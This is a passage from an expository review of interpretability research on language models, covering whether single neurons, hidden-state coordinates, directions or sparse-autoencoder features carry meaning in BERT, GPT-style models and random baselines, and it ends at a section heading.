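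In the real data, when the researchers compared a unit's top ten sentences from two corpora, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, the top sentences from one corpus activated the unit more strongly than those from the other, so some of the conflicting patterns may come from comparing a unit's strongest responses with its moderate ones.

Separate regions explain why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The second proposed cause is that sentences with similar CLS states tend to resemble each other. If a unit's top ten sentences come from one neighbourhood, they will share a subject even if the unit has nothing to do with it. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the top sentences were to each other and to their nearest neighbours in all 768 dimensions, then calculated the overlap between the two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. The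 overlap averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). Within single corpora, though, the difference was significant at the 5% level in only two of the four. An overlap of 0.026 is also very low, so neighbourhoods probably explain only part of the effect.

A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many units. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units, and the most outlying 1% of Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers, and even when they removed the most outlying 10%.

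The third cause is the annotators. They disagreed about 38% of the random sets, and some saw patterns much more readily than others. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT's activations could represent a concept such as mathematics. If it is a *global concept*, sentences about mathematics become more common along some direction (a single unit or a weighted sum of units), wherever you start. A *dataset-level concept* also has such a direction, but the trend holds only in the region that one corpus occupies. If it is a *local concept*, sentences about mathematics sit close together, but they don't become steadily more common along any direction.

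A unit's top ten sentences can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the researchers also looked at the whole range of each unit's activation. They took 915 tokens that appeared at least 100 times in every corpus. For each unit, they sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal groups, and counted how often each token appeared in each group. A unit and a token form a monotonic pair if the token's count rises at every step or falls at every step.

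Five random counts can come in 120 orders, two of which are monotonic, so the chance rate for one corpus is 1.7%. The actual rates in single corpora were between 22.7% and 29.6%, but only 1.9% of pairs were monotonic in all four.

The 1.7% applies to a single corpus, so it is the wrong baseline for this 1.9%. If counts were random, only about one pair in 13 million would be monotonic in all four corpora. A stricter baseline uses the rates observed in each corpus. If those were independent, we would expect 0.270 × 0.227 × 0.296 × 0.278, or about 0.5% of pairs, to be monotonic in all four. The observed figure is nearly four times as high. The ratio is larger still for pairs that change in the same direction in every corpus, since 0.8% rose in all four, compared with about 0.03% expected under independence.

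Some units have a stable relationship with particular tokens, about 17 tokens per unit, but most of these tokens are not the kind of concept that the top sentences suggested. The quotation mark was related to the most units (125), followed by "can" (120) and "is" (99).

### What the CLS state is trained for

The final state of CLS is an odd place to look for a sentence's meaning, because only the next-sentence task trains it directly. Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT on pairs of passages, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single sentences. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), later work found that other tokens and intermediate layers contain useful information about context that the CLS state discards.

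Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, ran 6,507 sentences through BERT to examine what the CLS state contains. They took the state after the small extra layer that prepares it for the next-sentence output. Its coordinates were so strongly correlated that one direction accounted for more than half of the variation, and three directions for 76%. The researchers therefore interpreted these directions instead of single units.

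One end of the strongest direction had short phrases without a verb, such as "High school career", and the other had mostly long sentences with rare names. Another direction picked out conversational replies such as "Yeah, I bet." The third strongest direction correlated with sentence length (0.57). Nikolaev and Padó point out that features like these help predict what kind of sentence comes next, and they found little sign of systematic distinctions in meaning.

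They got a similar result for each sentence's main word, which is usually a verb and has no special connection with the next-sentence task. In layer 3, the main directions mostly tracked frequent verbs such as "have" and "said". Layer 11 separated technical instructions from other sentences, but its strongest direction still had a correlation of 0.57 with sentence length. These interpretations are based on the extreme sentences in a single corpus, so Bolukbasi and colleagues' warning applies to them too. The correlations with length are more reliable because they cover every sentence.

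Sentence length also complicates the 1.9% result. If a unit's activation rises with length, the sentences in its top group will contain more of almost every common token, and this will happen in all four corpora. Unless the counts correct for length, some of the global relationships may reflect long sentences rather than the tokens themselves.

### Units across a much larger collection

Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, are more optimistic about single units. They pooled 82 million sentences from six corpora and, for each of BERT's hidden-state coordinates, collected the 10,000 sentences that activated it most strongly. They measured activation by averaging the coordinate over all the tokens in a sentence rather than using CLS. A program then found the words and grammatical patterns that recurred in those sentences,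 so the results depended less on people's impressions.

For unit 200 in layer 6, 82.2% of the top sentences were tweets, although tweets made up about 2% of the pool. Frequent words included "lol" and "haha". Oba and colleagues called this unit the Social Media neuron. Another unit in the same layer responded to sentences about the Olympics, and a unit in layer 9 responded to sentences about species and genera.

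Ten thousand sentences are much better evidence than ten, and pooling the corpora shows which corpus activates a unit most, but it doesn't show what the unit responds to in the others. The Social Media unit might respond to informal language in every corpus, or it might respond to something quite different in novels.

The neurons' names also simplify what the researchers found. The top sentences for the Noun neuron were 91.7% nouns, but they averaged only 3.8 words and were full of names such as "William" and "John". An average over fewer tokens can reach extremes more easily, which may be why short sentences dominate some of the lists. Of the Positive neuron's top sentences, 80.2% came from positive texts, but one of their most frequent words was "chapter".

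Oba and colleagues also used a random baseline, a BERT with trained word embeddings but random weights everywhere else. In the trained BERT, units in deeper layers were more selective for parts of speech and for positive or negative sentiment, while selectivity in the baseline was unrelated to depth. The trained BERT also had more units that favoured one sentiment, even though its training included no sentiment labels. Because these comparisons don't depend on how someone names a unit, they are the study's best evidence that BERT's units learn to track things outside the label set.

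### Looking for words in single units

The sentences found to activate a unit most strongly always come from an existing collection of text. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid this limitation by adapting activation maximisation to text in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*. Words can't be changed in small steps as pixels can, so they gave BERT a weighted blend of all 30,522 items in its vocabulary and adjusted the weights to increase the unit's activation.

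The researchers did this for 924 units, 77 in each layer. Each unit was one coordinate of the 768-number vector that a feed-forward block adds to the hidden state, so these were not feed-forward neurons either. The optimised blends produced an average activation of 42.5. When the researchers tried every vocabulary item on its own, the best one for each unit averaged 1.28, about 3% as much.

The blends didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the closest word was 0.12, where 1 means two vectors point the same way. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". The word closest to a unit's blend was almost never the word that activated the unit most. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that single units do not encode words.

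This is good evidence that units don't each stand for one word, but the 3% figure needs careful interpretation. BERT never receives such blends when it reads text, so a unit's response to them may be unrelated to how it responds to ordinary text. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the blends may be adversarial inputs, like the noisy images that unconstrained activation maximisation produces in image classifiers. Each test input also contained only one token besides the special ones, so the test was unlikely to detect units that respond to phrases or kinds of sentence.

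Large groups of units did better than single units. For each of 100 words, Baeumel and colleagues found the units that the word activated most, relative to each unit's maximum for any word, and created a blend that activated the whole group. The original word was never the closest word to the blend when the group had 10 units, but it was in 67% of cases when the group had 250. The researchers recognise that the test is partly circular, because they used the word to choose the units. Still, it suggests that information about a word is spread over hundreds of units. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) had already described suggestive evidence that BERT distinguishes fine shades of word meaning, with much of the information in a relatively small set of directions, which need not line up with single units.

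### Feed-forward neurons as pattern detectors

A hidden-state coordinate combines contributions from every earlier layer, whereas a feed-forward neuron has its own incoming weights and its own fixed output vector. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) calls the weights a key and the vector a value. It argues that the key detects a pattern in the text and the value adjusts the model's prediction to fit that pattern.

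"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examines neurons in a 16-layer language model that predicts the next word, not in BERT. The researchers sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 feed-forward neurons and found the 25 training passages that activated each one most. They asked graduate students to look for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's passages. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

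One neuron in layer 1 responded to text ending in "substitutes". Another, in layer 13, responded to text ending with a range of times, such as opening hours, and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television programmes. Neurons responded mostly to wording in layers 1 to 9 and mostly to meaning in layers 10 to 16. When the researchers deleted the last word of a passage, activations changed less in the upper layers, which supports this division without relying on the students' judgement.

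The method has the same weakness as the song-title interpretation of unit 221, because all the passages came from one corpus. Geva and colleagues also didn't ask the students to look for patterns in random passages. An average of 3.6 patterns per neuron suggests that few neurons have a single meaning. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so several features share a neuron.

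### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for feed-forward neurons in BERT that express particular facts. They started from a fact and worked back to the neurons. For example, they gave BERT the sentence "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a mask token, and measured how much each neuron at the masked position contributed to the probability of "Dublin":

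score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(t·a) dt

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, P(z) is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron's activation is z, and P′ is the slope of P. The integral adds up the effect of raising the activation gradually from 0 to a, so the score equals P(a) − P(0). The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps. If the probability is normally 0.50 and would be 0.38 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.12.

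A high-scoring neuron might reflect the wording of the sentence rather than the fact, so Dai and colleagues repeated the calculation with several wordings. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the best one. From these, they kept the neurons that appeared for most of the wordings, and adjusted the required share of wordings until an average of two to five neurons remained per fact. The final average was 4.13. Because the procedure fixed the approximate number, this doesn't show that BERT needs only four neurons for a fact.

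Setting the neurons selected for a fact to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. The drop is partly expected, because the method selects neurons by how much the probability falls without them. The neurons also differed between facts, which is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts about different relations shared 0.09.

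The researchers then collected new sentences from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 for sentences that mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 for sentences selected only for mentioning Ireland. However, the missing word was "Dublin" in the first group and a random word in the second, so the neurons could have been responding to the kind of word that was missing. A few examples avoid this problem. With "Dublin" missing from both sentences, the average activation was 5.77 for one that called it Ireland's capital, but −0.30 for one about enjoying a famous Irish city.

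Dai and colleagues also edited facts by subtracting the embedding of the old answer from the fixed vector of each knowledge neuron and adding eight times the embedding of a new one. BERT's top prediction became the new answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. To erase a relation such as place of birth, they set the fixed vectors of 20 neurons to zero. BERT's perplexity rose by 106.6% on places of birth but by only 1.1% on other relations. These edits show that the neurons affect BERT's answers, but not whether they store knowledge.

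### A neuron for plurals

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They masked the first word in phrases such as "those horses" and looked for neurons that helped BERT choose between "this", "that", "these" and "those". One neuron was important for "these" and "those" with every noun they tried. Another was important for "this" in 93% of cases and for "that" in 75%. The search did not find the first neuron for the singular words or the second for the plural words.

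When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words became less likely, including words such as "several" and "both" that had not been used in the search. Most singular words became more likely, and words that go with both singular and plural nouns changed little. This is the clearest case so far of a single unit in BERT that matches something outside the network, and both the correlation and the intervention support the match.

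But the neuron doesn't quite follow the grammatical rule. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered rioting" is grammatical. "Scattered" is just more common before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that feed-forward neurons store patterns of word use rather than grammatical or factual knowledge.

They also object that these neurons have little effect on the result, since removing them changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. This small effect doesn't rule out that the neurons carry information about number, because many of BERT's other feed-forward neurons could be contributing to the same choice. Similarly, an image classifier can lose its bed unit and still recognise most bedrooms.

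Experiments on the larger models GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 raise a stronger objection. Niu and colleagues used ROME, an editing method that changes feed-forward weights without targeting single neurons. After an edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". If the edits had changed stored facts, the changes should have carried over to the reversed sentence and the synonym.

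### Single neurons in larger models

Larger models have too many neurons for people to examine by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations of the neurons in another language model. Niu and colleagues report that other researchers checked these explanations and found high error rates even in those with the highest confidence. Interventions based on the explanations also had little or no effect on the model's behaviour.

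*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader set of tests on five models, including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. In one test, a language model describes what activates a neuron, then uses that description to predict whether the neuron will be active on new text. This is a harder test than finding a theme in ten sentences, because a vague or mistaken description gives bad predictions. It would still miss a change like unit 221's if the new text came from the same source as the text used to write the description.

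Single feed-forward neurons scored similarly to features from sparse autoencoders, which researchers had developed partly because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. People who examined both by hand found recognisable concepts almost as easily among the neurons as among the features. So the results for BERT's CLS state do not mean that single units are generally uninterpretable, and feed-forward neurons may be better units to study.

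However, models can reach some of these scores with little or no training. Ye and colleagues tested how well a small classifier could use the neurons to recognise properties of a text, such as its sentiment. Neurons in a middle layer scored 0.827 in the trained 2-billion-weight version of Gemma-2 and 0.876 in trained Llama-3.1. In randomly initialised models, the scores were 0.798 and 0.837, so training added only about 0.03 and 0.04 on this test. Even random weights preserve a good deal of information about which words are in the input.

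## Single units, directions and learned dictionaries

A layer's activations form a vector, and you can get a number from it by reading one unit or by taking the dot product with any direction. If a layer has two units with activations of 3 and 1, the first unit gives 3, while the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Anyone who claims that hidden units have meaning therefore needs a reason to pick the units over all the other directions in the same space.

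### Rotating a layer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) argued in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual units, contains the semantic information. They took a network trained on handwritten digits and collected the test images that activated single units most strongly. One unit's images shared a round lower stroke, and another's shared a diagonal one. The images that most strongly activated random directions also had something in common, such as a loop at the lower left. The researchers saw the same pattern when they ran photographs through AlexNet.

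But they judged the images by eye, without scoring them or comparing them with randomly chosen images. They also acknowledged that a direction's top images don't explain how it behaves on other inputs. Random directions in BERT pass this kind of test as easily as units do, so the test may not be able to detect a difference between the two.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested whether training aligns nameable concepts with individual units by rotating a layer's coordinates. If such concepts lie along most directions, rotation should change which concepts the coordinates match, but not how many. If training aligns concepts with the units, rotation should lower the number of matches.

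Suppose one unit is active for lamps and another for beds, so a lamp gives (1, 0) and a bed gives (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

r1 = (x1 − x2)/√2
r2 = (x1 + x2)/√2

After the rotation, a lamp gives (0.71, 0.71) and a bed gives (−0.71, 0.71). The second coordinate responds equally to both, so it no longer matches either object. But no information is lost, because the next layer can reverse the rotation before doing its usual calculation.

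Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Each new coordinate was a mixture of all 256 units, with weights of around 1/16. The rotated coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units. When the researchers increased the rotation gradually, the number of matched concepts fell. Reversing the rotation in the next layer leaves the network's output for each image unchanged, so its accuracy doesn't depend on interpretable coordinates.

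Zhou and colleagues also found a significant drop in a second network. For each of five concepts, they compared the best single unit with the best rotated combination, and the single unit matched most of the concepts better.

This is much stronger evidence than a row of similar images. A random direction's top images can look alike because they are close together in activation space, even when the direction also responds strongly to many unrelated things. Network dissection lowers a direction's score for those other responses. The 80% figure depends partly on the scoring, which counts distinct concepts from a human list. If many rotated coordinates matched the same few concepts, the count would fall even though each coordinate still matched something. The experiment also compares units only with arbitrary directions, and a direction chosen to fit a concept might match it better than any unit.

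### Why the unit axes can matter

Units probably differ from random directions because ReLU acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees as above, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result therefore depends on which axes we use. Researchers call axes like these a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture treats them differently from other directions and so encourages features to line up with them.

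BERT's feed-forward neurons have a privileged basis for the same reason, because GELU acts on each neuron separately. There is less reason to expect one in the hidden state between layers, because the other parts of the network read from it and write to it mainly through matrix multiplication, and the matrices can absorb a rotation. If we replace the hidden state h by Qh, where Q is a rotation, and a reading matrix W by WQᵀ, the layer still receives WQᵀQh = Wh. The forum post *Content based privilege transformer residual streams* makes this argument and adds that trained models don't behave as the argument predicts.

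Normalisation complicates the argument. Transformers regularly rescale the hidden state to a standard size, which treats all directions alike, but they usually then multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor. These separate factors seemed a plausible reason for hidden-state coordinates to differ from other directions.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Anthropic researchers Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why these coordinates are not arbitrary in practice. They ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as causes, and provisionally attributed the effect to the optimiser, Adam. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) supports their conclusion about normalisation. GPT-2 models still had outlier activations, a few coordinates with unusually large values, after the researchers replaced normalisation's separate scaling factors for each coordinate with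 a single factor for the whole vector.

Adam depends on the axes because it divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent changes the first weight three times as much as the second, but Adam's first step changes them equally. If we rotated the axes so that the gradient lay along one of them, it would be (3.16, 0), and Adam would move straight along that axis. Rotating the axes therefore changes the direction of Adam's step, although the loss surface is the same.

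Two more experiments fit this explanation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trained less well in every setting when the researchers randomly rotated the whole space of weights, although ResNets, a family of image classifiers, were less sensitive. The forum post *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes training a language model with 12 million weights in two ways. The model developed outlier coordinates under Adam but had no privileged basis under plain gradient descent. If the model trained with plain gradient descent also learned less, that could explain part of the difference.

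BERT was trained with Adam, so its 768 hidden-state coordinates may well be special in this statistical sense. That doesn't give them meaning, because a coordinate can stand out by being very large for almost every token without matching any concept.

### More features than dimensions

Even where the axes are privileged, a unit may respond to several features because of superposition. The simplest example stores three features in a plane, along three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other:

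d1 = (1, 0)
d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only the first feature is active, the activation vector is d1. We read each feature by taking the dot product of this vector with the feature's direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, and a ReLU sets them to 0, leaving only the active feature.

When the first two features are both active, the vector is d1 + d2 = (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU again removes the negative reading. The output still shows which features are active, but each appears at half its strength. When all three are active, the vectors add up to zero, which is the same result as when no features are active.

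The scheme works well only if features are rarely active together. Suppose each of the three features is active for 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Exactly one is active for about 13.5% of inputs, and two or more are active for only 0.7%. The network can therefore represent a third feature with errors on only a small share of inputs.

The first coordinate in this example is 1 when the first feature is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so it responds to all three. Units that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in their own small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests.

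Superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons could be active at once, but many neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with the example of a single neuron that can only be on or off. The input has one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is always followed by a different word.

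If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly after A and has to guess among three words otherwise, so the average cross-entropy loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model has to guess between two words in every case, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron that mixes A with B. Some polysemantic units may mix unrelated things only because doing so improves the predictions.

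### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store features in superposition, the directions have to be found somehow. A sparse autoencoder learns them from a large collection of activations. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train after the main model is finished and without changing that model. For an activation vector x, it calculates a strength f for each of its features and then tries to rebuild x from them:

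f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)
x̂ = b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + …)

W, b, c and the directions d are learned. The first part of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity so that only a few features are active for each input. λ sets the balance between the two. The set of directions is often called a dictionary.

The penalty is needed because an overcomplete dictionary, one with more directions than dimensions, can describe the same vector in many ways. In the plane above, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both give (0.5, 0.87), because the three directions add up to zero. The total activity is 2 for the first description and 5 for the second, so the first has the smaller penalty.

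But if the dictionary had room for a fourth direction, pointing along (0.5, 0.87), it could describe the same vector with one feature at a strength of 1, which is even sparser. That feature would stand for "the first two together", although we built the example from three separate features. A sparse description of a layer therefore does not always use the features that produced it, and the description can depend on the size of the dictionary.

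Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a language model with one layer and 512 feed-forward neurons. They learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. They argue that a typical feature is interpretable, and that some features have specific effects on the model's output without corresponding to any single neuron. Because they trained the autoencoders only on activations, those effects are a partly independent check on the features' interpretations.

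They also considered whether models are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. They took no position, but they saw the presence of similar features in different models as some evidence that features are real. They chose a simple autoencoder partly because a more powerful method might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model itself can't use.

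Researchers have also applied the method to image models, and it supplied the features for Colin and colleagues' clicking test.

Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read through. Researchers therefore have a language model explain each feature and score the explanation on new passages, much as Ye and colleagues did for neurons. In a "detection" test, the language model uses the explanation to identify which passages activate the feature. In a "fuzzing" test, each passage has some words marked, and the language model has to identify the passages where the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. A good score shows that the explanation predicts the feature's activity, but not that the model being studied learned the feature.

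### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked what this procedure finds in networks with random weights. They used language models from the Pythia family, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on the hidden states of five versions:

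| Version | Weights in the layers | Vector for each token at the input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Trained |
| Randomised throughout | Random, with the trained weights' mean and variance | Random, but the same each time the token occurs |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
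| Control | Trained | New random numbers each time the token occurs |

Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the hidden state has coordinates. The autoencoders kept only the 32 strongest features for each token instead of using a penalty. Heap and colleagues picked 100 features at random from each dictionary, used a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to explain them, and scored the explanations mainly by fuzzing. The score was the chance that the language model would rank a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

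In the largest model Heap and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion weights, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. The randomised versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on the usual measures of reconstruction. The similarity held when they changed the size and sparsity of the dictionaries, and when they trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text.

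The gap was larger in small models. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. The scores therefore don't always overlap, but they do in the larger models, where people most need automatic methods.

#### What the random features respond to

Heap and colleagues' published examples show why random networks can score so well. A feature in layer 12 of the step-0 model responds to the word "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, training simulators or Asics running shoes. Another step-0 feature responds to "papers", whether these are abrasive papers, student essays or a vehicle's documents. One feature in the fully randomised model responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

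These features respond to a sequence of letters regardless of its meaning. The language model sometimes explained them by meaning instead. For example, it described the "Stark" feature as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something.

Heap and colleagues measured how closely features depend on single tokens by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens. The entropy is 0 if all the activity falls on one token and 3 bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers, so features there depended less on any one token. In the randomised versions, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

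The control had high entropy in every layer, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of learning. The control's features responded to many tokens with no discernible pattern, and their explanations scored badly. In the randomised models too, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and had explanations that predicted their activity, so these are the best candidates for something learned. They were easy to miss because the average score counts a feature for one word as much as a feature for an idea.

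#### Why randomness preserves words

A random network receives text that already has a structure. Each word occurs in only a few places, and in every version except the control, the network represents a token by the same vector each time. Multiplying by random weights moves these vectors without merging them. In the plane with three features, for example, the matrix

W = [2 1; 0 1]

moves the three directions to (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87, −0.87). They are still three separate directions, and an input with one active feature still lies along one of them. An autoencoder could find the new directions just as it found the old ones.

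Heap and colleagues found that a small random network with ReLU units also preserved this structure and may have sharpened it. When they gave such a network inputs with no sparse structure, its outputs could be described almost as sparsely as those for structured inputs. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of the text or add their own.

The "papers" feature is a grounded state under the definition used here, because a test ties it to a particular word. But training did not produce this connection. The network supplied a distinguishable vector, the text supplied repeated uses of "papers", and the language model that wrote the explanation supplied the word's meaning. Finding that an internal state tracks a word is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything about it.

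Learning should show up in features whose response depends on more than the token. A feature might respond to several words with related senses, or to "trainers" when it means running shoes but not when it means tennis coaches. If the token vectors are random, "doctor" is no closer to "physician" than to "gravel", so token identity alone can't explain a feature that responds consistently to both "doctor" and "physician". The version that kept the trained embeddings is an intermediate case, since the embeddings may preserve some learned relationships between words even when every later layer is random.

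The result also depends on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that ideas in language often correspond to rare items in the input, while useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not. Their experiments covered one family of models and one collection of text. They claim only that a high average score can't show that dictionaries for trained models contain anything learned.

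### A return to the original units

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers gave up on neurons too soon, partly because they compared autoencoders with the wrong units. Earlier studies often used the coordinates of the output that a feed-forward block adds to the hidden state, after the block's output weights have mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, at the stage where the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis.

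They tested Llama 3.1 8B on agreement between subjects and verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". A method estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring neurons as a circuit. They then set every other neuron to its average activation and measured how much of the preference remained:

faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit − preference with nothing) / (preference in the full model − preference with nothing)

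"Nothing" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, is calculated with the circuit averaged out and everything else kept. A good circuit has a faithfulness close to 1 and a completeness close to 0, since little of the preference should remain without it.

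About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 for each token, gave almost perfect scores on both. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. Under an older method of estimating contributions, circuits made of the block's output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. We'd expect this if a nonlinearity makes its own axes special while the hidden state is less tied to any particular axes.

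Neurons also have an advantage when the aim is to describe what belongs to the network. A complete list of neuron activations is exact, whereas an autoencoder only approximates those activations and leaves the error unexplained.

A small circuit can still be hard to understand, however. Arora and colleagues also tested a version of the model on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state, and scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

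Turning down one neuron in the "say a capital" group had a similar effect across a set of 50 questions, making the model name the state instead of its capital in most of them. This is strong evidence that a single neuron can have a consistent role. But the explanation of the Texas circuit leaves out 234 of its neurons, and some of those it includes fit their group names only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

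#### Signs of hidden-state coordinates

Nalagatla, in *Bag of Dims*, makes a bolder claim from work at Amazon, that the hidden state's own coordinates are enough. In this account, whether a coordinate is positive or negative carries content, and its size carries confidence. Nalagatla ran every vocabulary item through four language models on its own and recorded the signs. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or countries, he used 50 example words to find coordinates whose sign separated members from the rest of the vocabulary. Each coordinate's score was

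score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

where p is the share of category members for which the coordinate is positive, and q is the share for the whole vocabulary. A new word belongs to the category if enough of its signs match the pattern.

The sign patterns distinguished categories with average scores between 0.975 and 0.993, where guessing would score 0.5. Training creates much of what the method detects. In one model, the best single coordinate for a category scored 0.80 on average after training. With random weights, the average was 0.61 and no category reached the 0.75 threshold. Similar patterns appeared in vision transformers. At a threshold of 0.70, single coordinates separated 9 of 12 broad categories of photograph in a model trained without labels and 11 of 12 in a model trained with them.

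These results don't show that single coordinates are the right units, though. A coordinate that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of all words would score 0.80. Since animal words are a tiny part of the vocabulary, nearly all the words with positive values would not be animal words, as with the airplane unit in VGG-16. The high scores come from counting signs over many coordinates, and the patterns Nalagatla found without labels used around 900 of the 2,560 coordinates in one model.

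Counting matching signs over that many coordinates would also work with other axes. If we draw axes at random, two vectors at an angle of θ degrees have the same sign on an expected share of 1 − θ/180 of them. With 2,560 random axes, two vectors 60 degrees apart would agree on about 1,707 signs, and two at right angles would agree on about 1,280. The count therefore roughly measures the angle between two vectors and needs no special coordinates. Nalagatla compared trained models with random ones but did not test rotated axes. To show that the original coordinates matter, he would have to repeat the analysis after a random rotation, as Bau and colleagues did for AlexNet.

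He offers two other arguments. A trained linear classifier gave coordinates weights whose signs almost always matched the sign patterns, and a more flexible network classified the words no better. But a linear classifier uses a weighted sum of all the coordinates, which is a direction. Its success shows that the categories are easy to separate along a direction, which could be true whichever axes we use.

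Nalagatla also reversed the signs in a category's pattern while the models were running. In Qwen 3.5-4B, this lowered the output scores for words in the category by 10 to 14 points, so the patterns do affect the model's output. His main results report roughly zero effect from reversing the same number of random coordinates, but the detailed figures include drops of up to 4.3 points. For countries in Mistral 7B, the drop was 6.2 points for the category's own pattern and 3.9 for random coordinates. Reversing one coordinate did almost nothing, and the effect appeared only when he reversed about 200 to 500. A pattern across hundreds of coordinates therefore seems to be what has a consistent effect in the hidden state.

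### Regions instead of directions

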